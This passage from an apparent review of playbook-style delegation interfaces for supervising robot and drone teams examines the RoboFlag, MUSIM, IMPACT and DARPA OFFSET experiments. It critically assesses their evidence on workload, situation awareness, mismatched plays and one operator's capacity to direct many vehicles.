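In a 2005 follow-up, twelve paid participants directed either more or fewer robots than a simulated adversary had, using a flexible or a restricted interface. The results supported earlier findings that brittle automation causes problems in the timing of actions. Both the number of robots and the type of interface affected how well the person and the robots worked together. Earlier research had found that operators with small teams struggled more when they could use only automation. This makes sense if plays are brittle, because a small team has no spare robot to cover for one that is in the wrong place.

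However, the follow-up and the 2006 paper both had twelve participants and varied the size of the participant's team around that of the opponent's. They may share some data, so it is safer not to count them as two independent confirmations.

The same results could also mean that the plays were simply slow. If "circle offense" always took a roundabout route to the flag, play-only missions would take longer every time, and operators with waypoints would save time by avoiding the play, even if the play never failed. Average mission times can't distinguish a play that is always a few seconds slow from one that usually works well but occasionally goes badly wrong.

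The two explanations predict different patterns across individual trials. If the plays are brittle, play-only mission times should vary widely, with some fast wins and some very long games. Operators who are free to choose should start with plays and switch to waypoints shortly after the opponent does something unexpected, and switching should improve their chances. If the plays are merely slow, the delay should be similar from trial to trial, and experienced operators should stop calling those plays from the start. A record of every command, matched to the opponent's movements, would show which pattern occurred.

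Furukawa's model can't settle the question either, because he assumed the rates at which operators stepped in rather than measuring them from participants. He assumed that operators would need to step in twice as often with eight robots, but if the brittleness account is right, a larger team might tolerate a misplaced robot without any correction.

The override explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not isolate it. Later experiments with simulated drones used a cleaner method, giving operators a play that the experimenters knew was unsuitable to see how the operators responded.

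### What the game revealed about situation awareness

There is little direct evidence that operators using the flexible interface had good situation awareness, though their good performance might suggest it, since an operator has to notice that a play is failing before overriding it. An earlier RoboFlag study by Parasuraman, Galster and Miller (2003) varied the opponent's style of play and the uncertainty of the environment. According to Shankar and colleagues, participants in that study rated their own awareness, and the ratings showed no significant overall differences between conditions, which doesn't establish that awareness stayed the same.

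Shankar and colleagues then used a version of the same questionnaire to compare three screen layouts. Their 24 volunteers, most of whom had no experience with robots, trained for ten minutes on the original layout and then played with two new ones. Interface One grouped the play buttons into offence, defence and general commands, and hid the game settings. Interface Two changed each robot's colour from green to orange to red as its fuel ran down, and used its shape to show whether it was running an offensive, defensive or general play.

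Participants rated demand, supply and understanding from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings with the SART formula:

| Layout | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Calculated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.21 | 3.25 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| Interface One | 3.75 | 5.13 | 5.46 | 6.83 |
| Interface Two | 3.50 | 5.46 | 5.58 | 7.54 |

The calculated score rose 6.12 points from the original layout to Interface One. Understanding contributed 2.79 of those points, a little under half. The rest came from lower demand and a greater supply of attention, so the total overstates the improvement in understanding.

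Even the gain in understanding is hard to interpret, because every participant used the original layout first, while still learning the game. They would probably have reported better understanding in their second game even if the screen had stayed the same, and the researchers acknowledged that the order may have skewed the results. The researchers did not record game scores, so they could not check whether participants who felt more aware also played better.

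The comparison between the two new layouts is more relevant to playbook control. It is also fairer, because half the participants used each layout first. Interface Two showed the type of play each robot was running, which should help an operator judge whether a robot is behaving as intended. Its ratings were slightly higher, but the differences were not significant. The researchers said their experiment lacked the statistical power to separate the effect of the extra information from that of the tidier screen. All three layouts used plays, so the study could not show whether plays themselves help or harm awareness.

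Because RoboFlag is a simulation, an experimenter could test that question with SAGAT by freezing the simulation and asking participants which robot is lowest on fuel, where the nearest opponent is, and what a robot on "patrol border" will do if that opponent crosses the line. If people using only plays answered less accurately than people using only waypoints, a loss of awareness would be a much more likely explanation for the slower switching under automation than a badly arranged set of buttons.

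## Multi-drone simulator experiments, including plays that do not fit the situation

In RoboFlag, researchers had to infer from mission times whether a play had failed. The US Army's Multiple UAV Simulator (MUSIM) let researchers script what ground vehicles would do, so they could decide in advance whether the available plays would suit an event. Some MUSIM experiments gave operators plays that closely matched their tasks, while others also tested plays that did not.

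### Attacking a target in two steps instead of six

In 2009 Lisa Fern and Robert Shively compared three levels of automation for an operator supervising several drones. With "tools", the operator carried out each step separately. With "scripts", the software combined some of the steps for a single drone. With "plays", it coordinated several drones at once. The difference is easiest to see in the commands for attacking a target:

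| Level | What the operator does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Arms the laser, points it at the target, sends the coordinates to the armed drone, switches to that drone, arms the missile, fires | 6 |
| Scripts | Selects the "Lase" script, switches drones, arms the weapons, fires | 4 |
| Plays | Selects "Prosecute Target", fires | 2 |

Operators acted faster with plays, were more accurate on a secondary task and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX. Later researchers often cite the experiment for its workload result. Fern and colleagues cite it with studies from 2010 and 2011 as evidence that plays improve performance and reduce workload, compared with manual control or with automation for one drone at a time.

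The faster attacks are unsurprising, since the play removed four of the six steps, including the switch between drones. The better performance on the secondary task is more informative, because it suggests that operators had attention to spare.

None of these measures shows how well operators understood what the drones were doing. The shorter procedure may also make it easier to miss a wrong target. Someone who arms the laser, sends coordinates and switches aircraft looks at the target several times before firing, and may notice that it is the wrong vehicle. With the play, the operator has one decision left after the call. An experiment that included wrong targets could test whether people use the extra steps to check the target or simply click through them.

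The Army also tried plays on real vehicles. A demonstration at Fort Ord, California, in April 2009 combined a real helicopter drone and a real ground rover with two simulated aircraft. A second, at Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011, used two real and two simulated aircraft, with plays for watching a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In one example of a play for troops under fire, one drone watches over the troops and looks for a way out, another provides a wider view and a third drops medical supplies.

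The organisers listed reduced workload and high situation awareness among the features of the 2009 demonstration. A proof of concept can show that the software works outside the laboratory, but it can't establish either benefit without a comparison condition.

### An event that needed manual control

In 2010, Tyler Shaw and colleagues, including Miller, Parasuraman and Fern, tested directly what happens when plays do not fit the situation. Participants supervised three simulated drones at different levels of delegation, with events arriving at a slower or faster rate. They also encountered an unexpected event that none of the high-level plays suited, so they had to take manual control.

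Operators with the most powerful plays responded fastest, as long as they could also return to manual control. If plays put operators out of the loop, this group should have responded slowest. They also performed better on the rest of the mission at both event rates.

A difference in measurement may explain why this seems to conflict with the RoboFlag experiment, in which participants switched tasks more slowly at a high level of automation. The RoboFlag researchers timed only the switch itself, while Shaw and colleagues timed the whole response to an event, including the time before the operator noticed it. Plays could slow the change to manual control and still shorten the whole response if an operator who isn't busy placing waypoints notices the event sooner.

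The result is encouraging for playbook control and is some of the most direct evidence that operators can leave a play when they need to. The advantage depended on access to manual control, which supports the idea from RoboFlag that such access matters. But a surprise only works once or twice per participant, so experiments of this kind yield few measurements. The event also gave participants something to respond to, whereas an operator whose play leaves part of a road unwatched has to notice the gap without a prompt.

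### Why a play might not fit, and what that could do to the operator

Miller, Shaw and colleagues took up the problem more generally in 2011, with a taxonomy of non-optimal play environments.

Having only a poorly fitting play probably makes different demands on the operator than having no play, and it may be more dangerous because it gives the operator a reason to think that the drone is doing the job. Suppose a drone is circling a building to watch its exit, and a vehicle drives out and disappears among tall buildings. If the menu has no play for searching streets, the operator can see at once that the job needs manual control. But if the menu has a play for watching a road, the operator could call it for one nearby street, and the drone would fly a sensible path and return clear pictures while the vehicle escaped down another.

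Miller, Shaw and colleagues wanted to know whether experience with good plays would make people worse at handling situations the plays did not fit. They named four possible causes of such a decline: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias. The table shows how each could affect a drone operator and how an experiment could detect it.

| Possible cause | What the operator might do | A suitable test |
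|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Stop checking plays that have always worked | Present many events that suit the play, then one that does not |
| Expectation | Mistake a new situation for the usual one | Make an unusual event look familiar at the start |
| Loss of training | Forget how to fly the drones and aim the cameras by hand | Remove the plays after weeks or months of use |
| Automation bias | Choose a play because the software offers it | Offer a poor play when manual control would work better |

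The distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. More practice with manual control might help an operator who has forgotten how to aim a camera, but it would do little for one who knows how to aim it and never thought to check the picture.

They also affect how much a single test can show. In 1993, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people missed more failures when an automated system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A short session with frequent surprises may therefore keep operators more alert than they would be at work, where the same play might succeed for months. Loss of training is even harder to study in a laboratory. Participants who learned manual control that morning have had no time to forget it, so a quick recovery in the afternoon is weak evidence of how quickly an operator who hasn't flown by hand since last year would recover.

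The three experiments in the 2011 work explored some of the conditions in the taxonomy. Together with the 2010 result, they suggest that a mismatch between play and situation does not always leave an operator helpless. The fast response in 2010 counts against severe complacency, at least for an event that the operator could see and had the means to handle. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because the event called for a different action and the experiment did not present participants with a plausible wrong answer. Rovira's battlefield experiment, in which accuracy fell sharply when an aid recommended the wrong option, was a closer test of that bias.

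### Two operators sharing three or five drones

The other MUSIM experiment, by Fern and colleagues, addressed a limit on how many drones one person can use. In earlier studies, operators with three or more drones struggled to process all the video and left some of the aircraft underused. Two operators sharing a pool of drones might do better, because either could lend an aircraft to the other for more urgent work.

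In each eight-minute mission, one operator watched the exit of a building in a dense downtown area while the other watched a suburban road. Both could see every drone's video, but only one could control each drone at a time. To borrow a drone, an operator pressed a "request" button and waited for the partner to approve. The experimenters told participants to hand over a drone if the partner needed it for a higher-priority task.

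There were four tasks, in this order of priority:

1. Attack armed vehicles. A military vehicle could suddenly acquire a gun, and the operator then had to confirm it with a second drone's camera before firing.
2. Find other military vehicles and track them until they stopped or became armed.
3. Mark civilian vehicles as friendly.
4. Answer messages in a chat window.

Each pair worked with manual control, with sensor tools and with plays. The sensor tools helped operators manage the cameras but did not fly the drones. One drew a line from each drone to the spot its camera was viewing, and could preview which other drones would have a clear view of that spot. Another adjusted a camera's zoom as its drone moved, so that the camera kept covering the same area. A third linked several cameras so that they all pointed at one place.

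The plays were "Route Recon", "Prosecute Target" and "Surveillance". With "Surveillance", the software sent one or more drones to circle a chosen point and aimed their cameras at it. The plays closely matched the mission's tasks, with "Surveillance" for the building, "Route Recon" for the road and "Prosecute Target" for the armed vehicles.

The main results were as follows. Accuracy is the share of all possible events that operators handled correctly.

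| Measure | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack, downtown | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Composite score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

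In their abstract, Fern and colleagues say that plays produced the best overall performance, citing higher accuracy and the highest composite score. The composite score was significantly higher with plays than with sensor tools, but not significantly higher than with manual control, so the experiment does not establish that plays improved the mission as a whole.

Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles, the most important task, was also similar with plays and manual control. Accuracy in tracking military vehicles averaged 59 per cent and did not differ significantly between any of the three conditions. Plays were clearly more accurate than manual control only in marking civilians, the third most important task.

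### How the composite score weighs the tasks

The scoring rules help explain the small lead for plays. Participants earned 50 points for a correct attack, 20 for tracking a vehicle, 5 for marking a civilian and 10 for answering a message. They lost 10 points for missing a military vehicle, 2 for missing a civilian, 5 for failing a message and 100 for firing on the wrong vehicle. They lost no points for failing to attack an armed vehicle.

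The number of military vehicles varied between missions. With three armed vehicles, seven others to track, 30 civilians and six messages, the maximum score would be:

(3 × 50) + (7 × 20) + (30 × 5) + (6 × 10) = 500 points

Marking every civilian would earn 150 points, as much as attacking every armed vehicle, although the instructions put armed vehicles first. Operators marked about 2.4 more of the 30 civilians with plays than they did manually. Each additional civilian marked was worth 7 points, 5 for the mark and 2 for avoiding the penalty. The total of about 17 points, or 3.3 per cent of the maximum, accounts for most of the 4.6-percentage-point gap between the composite scores. A commander who cared mainly about the armed vehicles would have less reason to prefer plays.

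The composite score leaves out speed, and Fern and colleagues argue that including it would have strengthened the case for plays. Downtown, where a vehicle can quickly disappear behind a building, operators took about half as long to attack armed vehicles with plays as with manual control.

But operators were just as fast with the sensor tools. The researchers think this is because tools and plays both let operators use one drone's camera position to bring a second drone's camera onto the target, which is hard to do by hand among tall buildings and other traffic. On the road, where vehicles took longer to find but stayed in the area longer, attack times did not differ significantly between conditions. The time saved downtown therefore seems to come from help with aiming the second camera, which a designer could provide without a playbook.

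The attack times for sensor tools may be misleading because they cover only the vehicles that participants attacked. With these tools, participants correctly attacked only about a third of the armed vehicles, and those may have been the easier ones.

### Did plays free the operator's attention?

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions and averaged about the middle of the scale. In the 2009 study, by contrast, plays reduced workload. Sharing the work with a partner may have made the manual condition easier. Participants might also have used any time the plays saved to do more of the other tasks, which would have kept them just as busy.

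Fern and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They treat marking civilians and answering messages as secondary tasks, and interpret the more accurate marking and quicker replies with plays as signs of spare capacity.

By contrast, participants answered fewer messages with plays (54.8 per cent) than with manual control (64.4 per cent). The difference was less than one message out of six, but it was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that manual control made people look around more of the screen, while plays and tools kept their attention on the camera pictures. They call this a possible tunnelling effect, which might lessen with training.

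Both interpretations could be right. An operator concentrating on the video might mark more civilians and overlook the chat window, but reply quickly after noticing a message. In that case, plays shifted attention from the chat to the video, and the effect on safety would depend on what appeared in the chat. A warning that friendly troops have entered the area is more urgent than a question about the number of targets.

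The researchers did not list a direct test of situation awareness among their measures. The chat questions came closest. Some were about how many targets the team had tracked or how many drones it was controlling, much like the awareness questions that some experimenters ask during a task. The control condition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the answers, so there is no sign that plays left participants less informed about these facts. But someone can count drones correctly without knowing why one has turned away or which stretch of road it will miss, which would require at least some understanding of the play.

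Self-ratings were also a poor guide to performance. Participants rated tools and plays equally useful, with an average of 6.75 out of 7, although they attacked armed vehicles only about half as accurately with tools as with plays. They did give low ratings to two individual tool functions, the zoom adjustment and the preview of other drones' views, and some commented that tools made attacks harder. Automation without an obvious use gave operators more to manage, and the researchers suspect that participants had not learned when each tool would help.

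### More drones, but no larger advantage for plays

In the experiment, the advantage of one control method over another did not depend significantly on the number of drones, although having five drones instead of three raised the average composite score from 55.2 to 61.7 per cent. If plays help mainly by letting one person direct more vehicles, their advantage should be larger with five drones than with three. But two people shared the five drones, so each had only two or three on average, and manual control may not have been difficult enough to reveal a difference.

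The extra drones helped most with marking civilians downtown, where accuracy rose from 47 to 60 per cent, compared with a rise from 62 to 70 per cent on the road. They made no significant difference to tracking or attacking. Fern and colleagues take this as evidence that participants assigned scarce drones to the most important tasks first.

Workload ratings were no higher with five drones, and the researchers concluded that operators could probably handle more. That conclusion is open to some doubt, because even with plays, participants failed to attack roughly four in ten armed vehicles while rating their workload as moderate. They may have been able to handle more drones, or they may not have noticed the vehicles they missed.

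### Who took part, and how well the plays fitted

The participants were twelve men aged 19 to 25, in pairs of friends or co-workers. All played video games at least ten hours a week, with an average of 14.2 hours. None had military experience or had flown aircraft or drones.

Skilled gamers may be unusually quick at steering a camera by hand, which would make manual control look better than it is for other people. They also practised general flying, camera control and drone sharing for about an hour before the main trials, but had only a briefing and two practice missions for each control method. However, a novice may accept a play that an experienced drone pilot would reject as unsuitable. It is hard to say which way these differences would shift the comparison.

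Another problem is that there were only six pairs. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between individual participants, but partners also affected each other, since neither could use a drone that the other was using. Six pairs therefore provide less independent evidence than twelve people working alone, and some of the results may be less certain than the reported significance tests make them appear.

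In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) tested another form of delegation with expert pilots from the German Air Force. It combined several ways of directing uncrewed vehicles, from assigning tasks to commanding swarms. Pilots can judge whether an automated plan makes tactical sense, which gamers recruited for a laboratory study cannot be expected to do.

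The close match between plays and tasks matters at least as much as the choice of participants. Fern and colleagues linked the benefits they found directly to that match. They warned that a small set of plays would probably fit badly where tasks change often, and argued that operators in those settings would need to be able to modify plays easily. Their participants could choose which drones to use, but the experiment did not test whether they could modify a play during a mission.

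## IMPACT: one operator and twelve vehicles defending a base

IMPACT is a control station that lets one person direct aircraft, ground vehicles and boats together, and change a play while the vehicles are carrying it out. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led its development, working with other branches of the US military. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) concludes from an evaluation of the station that one operator could manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

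The operator defends a simulated military base. The vehicles patrol until the operator gets a chat message about something, such as an unidentified boat. The operator then takes one or more vehicles off patrol to investigate or respond. Routine jobs, such as checking the ammunition store every 30 minutes, continue in the meantime. In the larger of two experiments, the operator had four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats, some of them armed.

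The ratio of one person to twelve vehicles doesn't count the sensor operator, who watched and interpreted the video at another station and reported by chat or radio. Participants in the Army's MUSIM experiments had to do that work themselves, and it took up much of their attention. IMPACT therefore can't show that one person could both direct twelve vehicles and interpret all their video.

### How the work is divided

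The 2002 mission planner checked and completed the whole plan. IMPACT spreads this work over several programs, as Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) explain in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*. If the operator asks for an aircraft to watch a building, the work divides like this:

| Who or what | Work |
|---|---|
| Operator | Chooses the play and the building, and adjusts the details |
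| Recommendation software | Suggests an aircraft, based on travel time, fuel use and other factors |
| Route planner | Finds a route that avoids no-fly zones |
| Monitoring software | Follows the play and warns the operator if the aircraft will be late |
| Sensor operator | Interprets the video and reports what it shows |

These programs run on Fusion, a software framework that Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper present in *Fusion* as a test bed for research on people working with flexible automation.

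The division lets an operator correct one part of a plan and keep the rest. If the software has no information about fog covering the building, for example, it may suggest an aircraft whose camera cannot see through it. An operator who knows about the fog can choose a different sensor or aircraft and still leave the route to the planner. But the operator has to realise that the fog matters and that the software has not allowed for it.

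### One play from call to completion

Participants practised on a simple play, surveillance by an aircraft at a location called Point Alpha. An operator using IMPACT would direct it as follows:

1. **Calling the play.** The operator clicks or touches the air surveillance icon and picks the location from a list or on the map. To call it by voice, the operator presses a foot pedal and says "air surveillance", followed by the place. In the second version of IMPACT, right-clicking a location or vehicle also opens a circular menu that contains only the plays relevant to it. A boat's menu has no plays for ground vehicles.
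2. **Judging the proposal.** The software suggests an aircraft and a route, which the map shows as a dashed line. The second version also has displays that explain the reasons for a plan. The operator can compare the vehicles by asking aloud which one would arrive soonest, and the software answers in speech and text.
3. **Changing the details.** The operator can specify a type of camera, name a particular vehicle or tell the planner what to optimise. The operator then clicks a tick or says "Confirm" to start the play.
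4. **Monitoring and editing.** The route becomes a solid line, and a list of active plays shows the aircraft's progress. The operator can still edit the play, for instance by making the aircraft circle in a figure of eight.
5. **Using the result.** The sensor operator reports what the camera has found, and the operator decides whether the event needs another play.

The circular menu removes plays that a vehicle cannot perform, but it can still offer poor choices, such as sending an aircraft to watch Point Alpha after the intruder has left. IMPACT lets operators change individual details of a play, which Fern and colleagues thought necessary where tasks change often. In the second version, operators can also steer a vehicle with the keyboard and mouse.

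### Displays meant to support situation awareness

IMPACT has four monitors. The operator plans on a touchscreen at the bottom, while a map above it always shows the current situation. This keeps a menu or half-finished plan from covering a vehicle that needs attention. The other two monitors show reference information and video from the vehicles.

Several of the displays help with Endsley's questions about what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next:

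| Display | Question it helps the operator answer |
|---|---|
| Map symbols and route colours | Which vehicles are on patrol, and which are working on the same play? |
| Solid and dashed routes | Has this play started, or is it still only a proposal? |
| Explanations of proposed plans | Why did the software suggest this vehicle or route? |
| List of active plays | Is the vehicle making the expected progress? |
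| Late-arrival warning | Will the vehicle get there in time? |
| Task manager | What has the operator still to do? |

The 2002 designers wanted a comparison between the play and the vehicles' behaviour, and the progress list and late-arrival warning provide part of it. In a separate paper, *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015), the laboratory studied how to present progress.

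A lateness warning won't help if an aircraft arrives on time but watches the wrong door. To notice that mistake, someone has to know why the commander wanted the building watched. In IMPACT, the knowledge needed may be split between two people, because the operator knows about the play and the sensor operator knows what the camera shows.

### Earlier experiments on mixing levels of automation

IMPACT followed several years of research at the Air Force laboratory on how much of each task to automate. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments that support giving operators some control, but it also warns of a danger in mixing levels of automation.

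One experiment compared ways of switching an operator's display from one drone's camera to another's. The new picture could appear at once, or the display could first pull back to a synthetic view from about 12,000 feet and then move in on the second drone. This transition took 7.5 seconds when fully automatic, while a semi-automatic version let participants look around from above and choose when to move in. The transition helped participants decide where to point the second camera. The results also suggested that operators should control the overhead view themselves, although the researchers thought a longer automatic pause might work as well.

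Another experiment compared three levels of automation for planning routes, with participants supervising either one vehicle or three. They took longest at the high level because they were checking the advice of an imperfect aid. Similarly, calling a play takes only a short command, but if the operator has to check the result, that may use up some of the time saved.

The next experiments combined two tasks. Participants assigned new photography jobs to drones, then changed the drones' routes to fit. Each task could have a low or high level of automation, which gave four combinations:

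| Assigning jobs | Changing routes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Similar |
| High | High | Similar |
| Low | High | Mixed |
| High | Low | Mixed |

Participants finished both tasks faster, on average, when the levels were similar. Because participants had reported a fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels were similar. The researchers also found further evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is set to do. For example, an operator might wait for the software to draw a route that the operator is supposed to draw.

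These results raise a problem for IMPACT, which lets an operator accept one play in full, specify most of another and steer a vehicle by hand. Miller had similarly suggested setting the automation's authority separately for each subtask. Dividing control this finely could make it harder for operators to remember which tasks the automation is handling.

However, the experimenters chose the levels in these studies. An IMPACT operator chooses them and may therefore remember them better, which is the usual argument for adaptable automation. That argument is weaker once twenty minutes and several plays have passed. A useful test would compare mode errors between operators who choose a mixture of levels and operators who are assigned the same mixture.

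The laboratory also worked on checking plans against the operator's rules. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that lets operators write these rules in English. The tool translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when, so that other software can check the mission against them. The rules could include prohibitions, which early playbook prototypes did not accept. The researchers developed the tool around a convoy escort mission, after studying how experienced staff reasoned through one.

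### The comparison with a conventional control station

The main evaluation compared IMPACT with a control station that represented the state of the art but had no plays or speech commands. All eight volunteers had relevant military experience, unlike the gamers in Fern's experiment. Six had flown drones, one had operated a drone's sensors and one was an expert in base defence.

The volunteers trained for a full day and returned on another day for four one-hour trials, two with each station. The researchers varied mission complexity by changing the number and timing of tasks, and varied which station the volunteers used first. *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (2017), a doctoral dissertation on the comparison, reports that the volunteers performed better with IMPACT and preferred it.

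IMPACT did better on several measures of mission performance. Participants needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays and rated the system as more usable. Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean lower workload, because one click to accept a plan after a minute of hard thought may take more effort than ten clicks through a familiar menu.

None of these results measures situation awareness directly. The researchers compared the two stations and two levels of mission complexity, but did not include automation failures as a condition. The better performance is consistent with good awareness, but it does not show whether participants would have noticed a bad recommendation. A researcher could test this by having the software suggest an aircraft with the wrong camera for fog, then recording whether the operator chooses a different aircraft before confirming the play.

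The commander's questions during the missions are a poor substitute for SAGAT as a test of awareness. One was how long it would take to get a show of force in place at a gate. IMPACT could supply much of the information, and querying it was usually the quickest way to answer. That is reasonable in a real mission, but it means a correct reply showed only that the operator could get the information, whether or not they already knew it.

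It is also unclear whether the plays, the displays, the recommendations or some combination of these helped participants. The dissertation credits ecological interface design, which is meant to make the possibilities and limits of the work visible on the screen. To isolate the effect of the plays, researchers would need a second station with the same maps, route planner and progress displays, where the operator assigned each vehicle separately.

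### Why operators mostly used the mouse

The designers wanted mouse, touch and speech to work at every step of every play. In an earlier simulation with three aircraft, participants could call a play by voice or drag symbols into "activity windows" with a mouse or finger, but they asked to switch between methods partway through a play. Speech had also shortened reaction times in a flight demonstration over an urban area, because operators could skip cumbersome menus.

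IMPACT's operators rarely used that freedom. The first experiment had six vehicles, 13 plays and a single 20-minute mission. Seven volunteers from an Air Force base took part, and six finished. Only two of them used speech to call a play during the mission, and one other used touch. Nobody completed a play correctly by touch. Correctly called plays took an average of only 2.5 seconds longer by speech than by mouse, but operators who used speech still confirmed the play with a mouse click.

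The designers then enlarged the play icons, changed the touchscreen and greatly expanded the range of phrases the software could recognise. In the second experiment, which also compared IMPACT with the conventional station, operators called 388 plays with IMPACT, three of them by speech and none by touch.

The equipment explains much of this. The touch area of each play icon grew from 6.35 to 7.94 millimetres across, but a US military standard recommends a 15.2-millimetre square, so even the larger icon had only about a fifth of the recommended area. The new monitor may also have required operators to reach further.

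Speech recognition did not improve either. For phrases that the system was designed to understand, the share of words it got wrong was 21.95 per cent in the first experiment and 23.38 per cent in the second. If errors occurred independently, the chance of getting all four words of a command right at the second rate would be:

(1 − 0.2338)⁴ ≈ 0.34, or about one in three

The real figure was probably higher, because errors tend to occur together and a system can sometimes work out a command despite a wrong word. Even so, an operator with a working mouse had little reason to risk an error.

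The three spoken plays may also show a problem with situation awareness. Two operators called a play by voice and went on to call others before confirming it. They eventually closed the unfinished plays, and spoken calls took an average of 14.23 minutes to complete. An operator who leaves a play unconfirmed may believe that a vehicle is on its way when it has not received the order. But these operators may have postponed the plays on purpose, and there are too few cases to tell.

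The map should have shown an unconfirmed route as a dashed line, so the operators probably had the information they needed. If they did forget, a reminder that a play was still waiting might have helped more than another map symbol. A warning that a vehicle will arrive late can't replace that reminder if the software only starts monitoring once the play begins.

Operators used speech for most of the commander's questions despite the recognition errors. A misheard question may waste a few seconds, but it wouldn't send a vehicle to the wrong place, as a misheard play could. Several operators said it was useful to question the software this way. The research team recommended expanding the feature, which could also let operators ask why a vehicle had turned instead of searching several displays for the reason.

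Operators using the mouse called plays in different ways. Seven of the eight used the circular menu on the map, which was the most common method overall. Three used the task manager, which linked each event to a checklist and the relevant plays, and two of them relied mainly on it. A checklist can remind a busy operator of a forgotten step, but it could also encourage the operator to apply the standard response to an event that only looks standard.

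### Dividing tasks with an automated teammate

A later experiment used IMPACT to study how an operator and a teammate, each with their own vehicles, should share the defence of the base. Of the 24 participants, 12 worked with another person and 12 with an automated teammate. Every participant tried two ways of organising the team, in four 30-minute missions of varying complexity. In one, the operator supervised the teammate, and in the other, the two worked as a team and divided the tasks by role.

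Teams that divided tasks by role performed better on every measure and had lower workload. This may be because the operator had fewer decisions to make about who should do what. The RoboFlag researchers had suspected that such decisions became a burden when one person directed eight robots. But dividing tasks by role depends on the roles suiting the mission. If all the trouble occurs in one teammate's area, that teammate may be overloaded while the other has little to do.

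Teams with an automated teammate performed about as well as teams of two people, but with only 12 participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability. Lower trust in the automated teammate is not necessarily a problem, because people should trust automation only as much as its reliability warrants. Researchers would have to vary that reliability to find out whether participants trusted the automated teammate too little, too much or about the right amount.

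The teammates coordinated through a task manager that showed each task's priority, who had it and whether it was complete. On average, participants rated it 4.42 out of 5 for making their next steps clear and 4.46 for putting tasks in a suitable order. They were less satisfied with how long it took to find information. Frost and colleagues report that participants had to open a separate window to see which parts of a task were done. Participants also wanted a clearer link between tasks and plays, and a quicker way to see who was responsible for what.

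The 2022 redesign addressed each complaint. A bar under each task fills in as its parts are completed. A task and the plays called in response to it have the same colour, so an operator can trace a vehicle's movement to the event that prompted it. Separate columns show the operator's own tasks, shared tasks and, if the operator wants, each teammate's tasks.

Frost and colleagues planned to compare this version with the original and expected operators to perform better with it. They also wanted to study how teammates could borrow each other's vehicles for a set time or a particular task. The colour link would then matter more, because an operator might see one of their own aircraft on the map carrying out a play that a teammate had called.

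## OFFSET: one commander and a swarm of about 100 robots

The controlled evidence from IMPACT covers at most a dozen simulated vehicles. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) put much larger groups of physical robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one person can.

They worked on CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), one of two teams that built a complete swarm system for the programme. Their evidence comes from the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 on a compact, densely built urban training site at Fort Campbell.

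The robots were small commercial machines that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They included one model of ground rover and four models of multi-rotor drone. The team had wanted at least 250 robots but had 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 drones, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Printed tags around the site stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. The robots read the tags with their cameras and interacted with some over Bluetooth. Tags for enemies or explosives could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon its task until a medic revived it.

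### Calling a play in virtual reality

The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a miniature 3D model of the site, with icons for the robots and for any tags they had found. It showed no live video because the team had tried video in earlier exercises and found that the picture quality and bandwidth were too poor.

CCAST's name for a play was a "tactic". In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Julie Adams says that the commander can select a play and make minor adjustments to it. To inspect a building, the commander would do the following:

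1. The commander points a hand controller at the building and picks "Surveil" from a menu.
2. The commander names particular robots, names a group, or leaves the choice to a central program called the dispatcher.
3. The dispatcher looks for nearby drones with suitable cameras, facing forward for the walls and downward for the roof.
4. Each drone plans its own route, flies above the rooftops to the building and descends to read the tags.
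5. The drones fly back when they finish. If one cannot find a clear path, the commander can send it a "Nudge", which makes it move a set distance and plan again.

The commander could also change a play's default settings or draw the area to search. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that strung many plays together, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. But one commander said there was no real way to change the plan's structure from inside the headset. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander usually called new plays.

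A measure called fan-out helps to explain why plays matter so much at this scale. Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, use it in describing the other OFFSET team's system, which also drew on playbook control:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to instruct it. Suppose each instruction takes 10 seconds. One person could then handle 100 robots individually only if each could go 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes, without attention. CCAST's drones had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If one play instructs ten robots, the commander has ten groups to look after, and each needs to last only 90 seconds:

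(90 + 10) ÷ 10 = 10 groups

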